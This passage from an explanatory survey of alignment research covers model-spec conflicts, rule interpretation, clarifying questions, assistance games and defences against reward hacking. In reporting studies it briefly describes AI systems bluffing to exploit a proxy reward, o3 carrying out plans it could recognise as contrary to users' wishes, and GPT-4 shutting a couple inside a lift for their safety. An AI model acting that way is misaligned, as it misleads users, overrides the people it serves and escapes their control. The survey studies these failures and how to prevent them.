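Some developers also write specifications for a model's overall conduct, which guide both training and the AI judges used in it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for gaps and conflicts in such documents. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a manager about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will "definitely"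 halve costs. The researchers gave more than 300,000 such requests to 12 models from four companies and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

Models from different companies could disagree because their developers want different things, so the researchers also had three AI judges check answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five models failed on 9.7 percent of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 percent where they disagreed least. If the specification were clear, the opposite pattern would be expected, because widely varying answers should usually include at least one that complies.

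Some of these failures came from conflicting rules. Under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid helping with harm, so any response to a request for risky information that might be for research can break one of the two rules. In other cases, the rules were too loose. When a user in danger asked how to build a gun from household items, every model refused and only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges marked all the answers as compliant.

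The judges also disagreed with one another, with each pair agreeing on 68 to 77 percent of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge found no false statements in it, while another considered the omission a breach of factual accuracy. A model trained on these verdicts would learn a different rule depending on which judge gave them.

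The researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. Even so, all five OpenAI models gave passing responses to 76 percent of a random sample of the requests. A shared failure is also weak evidence of a bad rule, because similar training could have taught all five models the same mistake.

### Borrowing from the law

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tried two legal methods for dealing with vague and conflicting texts on 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. They first asked five AI judges whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half the conversations.

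The first method copies the conventions that courts use to interpret statutes. The researchers told all five AI judges to read a rule the same way, for example narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose. This usually reduced disagreement, but how much depended on the rule.

The second method rewrites the rule, as a legislature or an agency might. A language model proposed new wordings and kept those on which 12 styles of interpretation agreed most. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

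$$D = -\,p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of interpretations under which an answer complies. $D$ is 0 when all 12 agree, 0.41 when one dissents and 1 when they split evenly.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | Must not "promote or condone" them | 0.27 to 0.03 |
| Must "respect" everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Must not "infringe upon" them | 0.35 to 0.10 |
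| Must "minimize overall threats to humanity" | Must "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.41 to 0.03 |

Most of seven human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning in these versions. But the first rewrite is less demanding than the original. An answer about fixing a spreadsheet plainly meets the new rule, but interpreters could reasonably disagree about whether it meets the old one, because it does nothing to oppose torture. Some of the gain in agreement probably came from making the rule easier to satisfy. He et al. acknowledge that consistent judgements may still miss what the rule's author intended.

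### Ranking rules or trusting judgement

A developer can settle some conflicts in advance by ranking the rules. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the draft as focused on human control. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody could test its effect on behaviour.

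Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company rewrote in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It gives reasons for its guidance and has only a short list of absolute prohibitions. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but warns that rigid rules can teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the user, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

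The two approaches overlap. Anthropic's document also gives priority to human oversight, and a model under Microsoft's code must still judge what counts as working around a rule. A ranking is most useful when the conflicting demands have different ranks, such as obeying a stop order and finishing the job. It does not help with the manager's paragraph about cloud computing if candour and following instructions have the same rank.

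### Why no list is complete

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that gaps in a reward are unavoidable because it resembles a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists and lawyers have long known that contracts can't cover every case. Their writers can't foresee everything, thinking through and drafting more terms costs money, and nobody can verify some of the things that matter. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop.

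In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a job has several parts and an employer can measure only some of them, it may be better to reward the measurable parts less. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to neglect creative problem-solving. Their argument suggests that adding measurable criteria to a rubric can also do harm. Applying it would mean giving less weight to items that are easy to check when the qualities they compete with are missing from the rubric. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied did nearly the opposite.

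People manage with incomplete contracts because they fill in the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention the vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around it, knowing that the contract implicitly forbids breaking things. A robot with the same reward would knock the vase over. They conclude that AI systems need a way to consult the norms around a task. They advise against building in fixed norms because the right answer depends on the situation. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, for example, the vase may not matter, unless the patients consider it sacred.

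Today's language models can often work out such implied terms. This is the strongest argument for writing down the purpose of a rule and trusting the model to interpret it. But interpreting rules by their purpose can also go wrong. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When the scenario included a lockdown against a deadly virus, GPT-4 shut a couple inside to keep them safe.

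A model may understand an implied term and still not honour it. A worker who ignores one may face a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience, but METR found that o3 sometimes carried out plans it could recognise as contrary to the user's wishes. A model also can't infer some details from the request. If asked to make an email warmer, a capable model can infer that it should keep the deadline, but only the user knows whether the recipient is an old friend or a client who complained last week.

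## Trials of asking the person, and of holding back under doubt

If a user requests a warmer email without saying whether it's for an old friend or an unhappy client, a chatbot could ask, or it could write something that suits either reader fairly well. Both responses treat what the user wants as uncertain. Asking takes up the user's time, while the compromise usually produces an email that isn't quite right for either reader.

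### Choosing a question

Most comparisons reveal little about an uncertain goal. In the earlier example of accuracy and length, only 30 of the 1,000 pairs could show which quality a rater cared about. A learner that chooses its own questions can concentrate on such pairs. The usual method, active preference learning, gives a probability to every possible set of reward weights $w$. It then picks the question $Q$ whose answer $q$ should reduce the uncertainty about $w$ the most:

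$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[H(w \mid q, Q)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty before the answer, and the second is the average uncertainty after it.

Suppose a learner thinks accuracy and length are equally likely to be the goal, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Asking raters to compare two answers provides no information if the more accurate answer is also longer, because raters would prefer it under either goal. If the more accurate answer is shorter, the comparison provides 0.53 bits when raters pick the answer that fits their goal 90 percent of the time, 0.12 bits at 70 percent, and less than 0.01 bits at 55 percent. The best question is therefore one that the person can answer reliably but whose answer the learner can't predict.

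The calculation assumes a model of how people answer. Someone with no settled view will still pick one of the two options, and the learner will treat that choice as evidence.

### Robots that ask about gaps in their teaching

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied a robot arm that learns to carry a cup of coffee from demonstrations. A person who is concentrating on keeping the cup upright may move it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind how close it gets to the laptop or just wasn't paying attention. Their model of demonstrations shows why:

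$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a movement, and $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures one feature of it, such as distance from the laptop. The weight $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they gave it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the demonstrations, so a lack of concern and a lack of attention look the same.

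The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. It compares each feature's variance with the variance in simulated demonstrations that either pursue or ignore that feature, then picks the set of neglected features that best explains the observed variances. A language model first removes features that most people wouldn't care about, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then tells the person what it is unsure of, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

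In simulation, this method generally needed fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random. But when the demonstrations neglected height above the table, the robot still did well from the start, because movements that served the other three goals happened to serve that one.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. All knew the four goals, and each gave new demonstrations under three conditions. The scores below are changes in true reward, scaled so that 1 is the full range of reward across the available movements.

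| Before demonstrating, participants | Average change in true reward |
|---|---|
| Received no guidance | −0.018 |
| Watched the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Learned which feature was uncertain | +0.021 |

The gain is small, and most of it came from how the robot used the demonstrations. Because the robot had named the laptop, it could treat the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the laptop. When the researchers removed this weighting, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The question seems to have helped mainly by revealing what the person was attending to.

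Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce participants' workload. Of the twelve, five preferred having the feature named, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. The robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show how people would respond if it named the wrong one.

In a second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the same researchers asked people to choose between two movements instead of giving extra demonstrations. Ordinary active learning starts from everything inferred from the demonstrations, including false conclusions about neglected features, and uses its first questions to correct them. The new method keeps what the robot inferred about well-taught features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. The robot then samples plausible sets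 of weights, calculates how a person with each set would answer each possible question, and asks the most informative one.

In simulations of two carrying tasks, this starting point improved on ordinary active learning by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four questions in one version of a task. If the robot wrongly marked a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and did worse until answers to its questions replaced that information.

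Twelve people tested the method by comparing simulated movements. Each answered 80 questions, ten for each of two tasks under each of four conditions. The corrected starting point significantly improved the learned reward, as did a sentence telling people which feature to focus on, and using both improved it further. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer, though participants didn't significantly prefer having it. As in the first study, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis.

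In simulations with a single neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions focused on that feature and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

Merker and colleagues also checked whether choosing is less work than demonstrating. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who made choices scored 17.4, compared with 24.2 for a separate group who guided the robot by hand. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it was smaller without the question about physical effort, with scores of 20.1 and 22.7. Choosing saves physical work, but it's uncertain whether it saves mental work.

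### Unclear requests and unclear feedback

A request can be unclear even if nothing went wrong in training. A user who asks for a warmer email is present and knows who will read it, so one question can clear up the request, and a wrong guess spoils only one email. When feedback is unclear in training, the raters have usually gone by the time anyone notices, and the learned reward affects every later answer. So a model can ask users good questions and still have learned the wrong goal.

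Training influences whether a model asks at all. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding each reply separately discourages questions, since a question doesn't complete the task. In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code at once but adds an unwanted step that deletes common words. Another first asks what the user needs. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the first reply. A test of the code gave both zero, because the first was wrong and the second contained no solution yet.

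To give credit for a useful question, the researchers simulated the rest of the conversation. The reward for a reply $m$ is

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far, $f$ is a simulated continuation, and $g$ is the user's goal. $R^*$ scores the whole conversation for success, brevity and engagement. On this measure, the reply that asked a question scored much higher.

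Wu and colleagues used this reward to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with another language model playing the user.

| Test with simulated users | Original model | Original model, told to ask questions | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Code passing its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Similarity to the intended document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |

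They also had 201 people write documents with one of the three assistants. The trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6 percent and saved people 10.4 percent of their time. Telling the original model to ask questions worked less well, because it often asked unnecessary ones. The trained model had a milder form of this problem, and one participant complained of having to repeat information.

A further test, on questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear, shows the trade-off better. The trained model asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent for the original model. But it answered only 72 percent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 percent. If a needless question is as bad as a missed one, the training is worthwhile only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous.

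### Asking about software tasks

An agent that misunderstands a programming task may do a lot of work before anyone notices. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o cut many of the details from the descriptions of 500 real software problems. Six models then tried to solve the problems, while a simulated user answered their questions from the full descriptions.

When required to ask questions, all six models solved significantly more problems than they did from the shortened descriptions alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the score it got with full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 reached 54 percent. The models almost never asked unless instructed to.

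In another test, each model received either the full or the shortened description and decided for itself whether to ask questions. The table shows the results when the models were told that asking questions was critical to success.

| Model | Asked about a full description | Didn't ask about a shortened one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 6% | 66% |
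| DeepSeek-V2 | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% |

Qwen 3 Coder is about as good at these programming problems as Claude Sonnet 4, so knowing when to ask is a separate skill from solving the problem. When they had to ask, Sonnet 4 asked four questions on average and Qwen asked six, but they obtained nearly the same amount of information. Sonnet 4 examined the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Its average number of steps still rose from 65 to 75 when it asked.

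Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed more details than real users tend to leave out, which should have made the gaps easier to notice. Their simulated user was also probably more patient than a real one. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. A later paper on software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026), measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success and which questions users can answer, then uses the results to design a training objective.

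### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) made uncertainty about the goal part of the machine's task. In its setting, now called an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn it from the person's behaviour while they work together. Asking, watching and waiting can all earn reward, because they help the machine avoid mistakes.

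Suppose an agent has to free up storage space and finds a large file. It believes there is an 80 percent chance that nobody needs the file. Deleting it is worth 1 if nobody needs it and −10 if somebody does, and asking subtracts 0.1. Deleting the file without asking is worth $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$ on average, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Asking and following the answer is worth $0.8 \times 1 - 0.1 = 0.7$ on average, so the agent should ask. It should delete the file without asking only if it is more than 99 percent sure that nobody needs it.

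For years, researchers could solve such games only in simple settings, because the machine has to plan for every goal the person might have. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for the construction game Minecraft, in a setting where the person could have any of more than $10^{400}$ goals. The assistant plans using a neural network's predictions of the person's actions and the reward. It outperformed assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning, and people who worked with it needed fewer actions to finish their buildings.

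The main objection is that the machine's model of the person may be wrong. If the file's owner approves every request without reading it, an agent that assumes approvals are always informed will ask, receive a yes and delete the file, for an average of −1.3, which is worse than deleting it without asking. An agent that knew the owner's habit would learn nothing from the approval and leave the file alone. Interaction also can't teach the machine a goal to which it gave zero probability at the start.

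Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, notes that assistance games need strong assumptions about human rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation alone can't supply those assumptions. But ordinary reward learning also depends on a model of the person, usually the Bradley-Terry formula. The need for such assumptions therefore weakens any guarantee that an assistance game is safe, without being a reason to prefer ordinary training.

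### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Often nobody is available to ask, or nobody knows there is anything to ask. A developer can then limit how far the policy moves from behaviour that people have already seen. The earlier example of the confident bluff shows how much the choice of limit matters. In it, the starting model bluffed once in a thousand answers, and the proxy scored a bluff twice as high as a good answer, although the bluff's true value was −1.

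| Method | Share of bluffs | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.3% | 0.86 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.2$ | 23% | 0.54 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 98% | −0.96 |
| Random choice from the best-scoring 10% | 1% | 0.98 |
| Random choice from the best-scoring 0.1% | 100% | −1.00 |

With the KL penalty, the usual one for language models, a modest change in $\beta$ turns an improvement into a disaster. Penalties like this have not done well in experiments either. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, and Tien and colleagues trained robots that exploited a similar penalty.

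The last two rows of the table describe quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the starting policy's possible outputs by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No output can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $q$ is 10 percent, a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can't rise above 1 in 100. The same limit applies to excellent answers, so one that the starting policy gives once in 10,000 tries will appear at most once in 1,000.

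This guarantee is only as good as the starting policy, and someone still has to choose $q$. Tests of best-of-$n$ sampling provide indirect evidence about that choice, because it can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as the starting policy does. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true score rose with $n$ at first and then fell. A quantilizer with too small a $q$ would probably fail in the same way.

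Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a penalty that weighs much more heavily on rare behaviour. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, the policy maximises

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $J(\pi, \tilde R)$ is the average proxy reward, $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the starting policy, and $r$ is its correlation with the true reward. For single answers, $\chi^2$ is $\sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - 1$. A policy that always gives the good answer has a $\chi^2$ of about 1, while one that always bluffs has a $\chi^2$ of 999. With the true correlation of 0.98, the objective is 0.91 for the first and −0.98 for the second, so the policy has no reason to bluff all the time.

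The formula's weak point is its reliance on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. A developer who had never seen a bluff would have found a perfect correlation. The formula would then set $\lambda$ to zero, removing the penalty when the developer needed it.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Developers can also consider every reward that fits the feedback and choose the option that does least badly under the worst of them. Lazzati and Metelli write this choice as

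$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathcal{L}(r, x)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set and $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if the true reward is $r$.

They illustrate the idea with a simulated person, Alice, who values three kinds of object along a road. The task is to estimate how strongly she prefers a policy that keeps steering right to one that keeps steering left. After six pieces of feedback, the answer could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The safest estimate was the midpoint, 0.20, which couldn't be wrong by more than 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The true answer was 0.39.

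Halving the worst possible error doesn't make the estimate useful, because the range includes zero and so the feedback didn't show which policy Alice preferred. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the smallest guaranteed loss may still be too large, in which case developers need more feedback or have to accept a weaker guarantee. Calculating the worst case can therefore also show developers when to ask for more feedback. The experiment estimated a single preference and didn't train a policy.

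*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* does train policies this way, against the worst true reward that has an assumed correlation with the proxy. In the bluffing example, its bound guarantees an improvement of 0.95 standard deviations for a policy that always gives the good answer. For a policy that always bluffs, the bound is a loss of about 3 standard deviations, which matches the actual loss.

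In the paper's experiments, this method was competitive with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on the true reward. That penalty uses a separate network to estimate how unusual each action is, and its weakness in the worst case came partly from its developers not training the network for long enough. Longer training greatly reduced how often the policy entered situations that the starting policy never reached. In a language-model test, the common precaution of averaging several reward models gave only a limited improvement over the starting policy.

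Preparing for every possible reward can make a policy too cautious, so the researchers also tried a version that considers only weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commuting time in a traffic task. It did best when the true reward used those features, but lost its advantage when the reward included others. The reported worst cases also leave out runs that reached situations the starting policy never visited, where the theory puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be.

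Singha tested a simpler form of caution, which reduces the estimated value of an action when the estimates or the raters disagree:

$$\text{adjusted value} = \frac{v}{1 + a\,d_{\text{estimates}} + b\,d_{\text{raters}}}$$

Here $v$ is the action's average estimated value, $d_{\text{estimates}}$ is the disagreement among several such estimates, and $d_{\text{raters}}$ is the disagreement among raters. The constants $a$ and $b$ set how heavily each kind of disagreement counts. With a total penalty of 3 in the denominator, an action worth 8 on average scores 2, so an undisputed action worth 3 ranks above it.

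In a small grid world, a goal was worth 10 points and several traps gave misleading rewards. Three simulated raters scored each move. Over the last 100 episodes, the cautious agent entered traps 274 times, 93.6 percent fewer than the standard learner's roughly 4,290. Average reward also fell, from 165.87 to 1.23. Singha says the low reward is intended, because the agent gives up the traps' points. But since the goal was worth 10 points, an average of 1.23 also suggests that the agent seldom reached it.

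The method assumes that rewards are more likely to be wrong where estimates or raters disagree. But if all the raters mistake a hovering robot hand for a grasping one, their agreement gives the agent no reason to be cautious.
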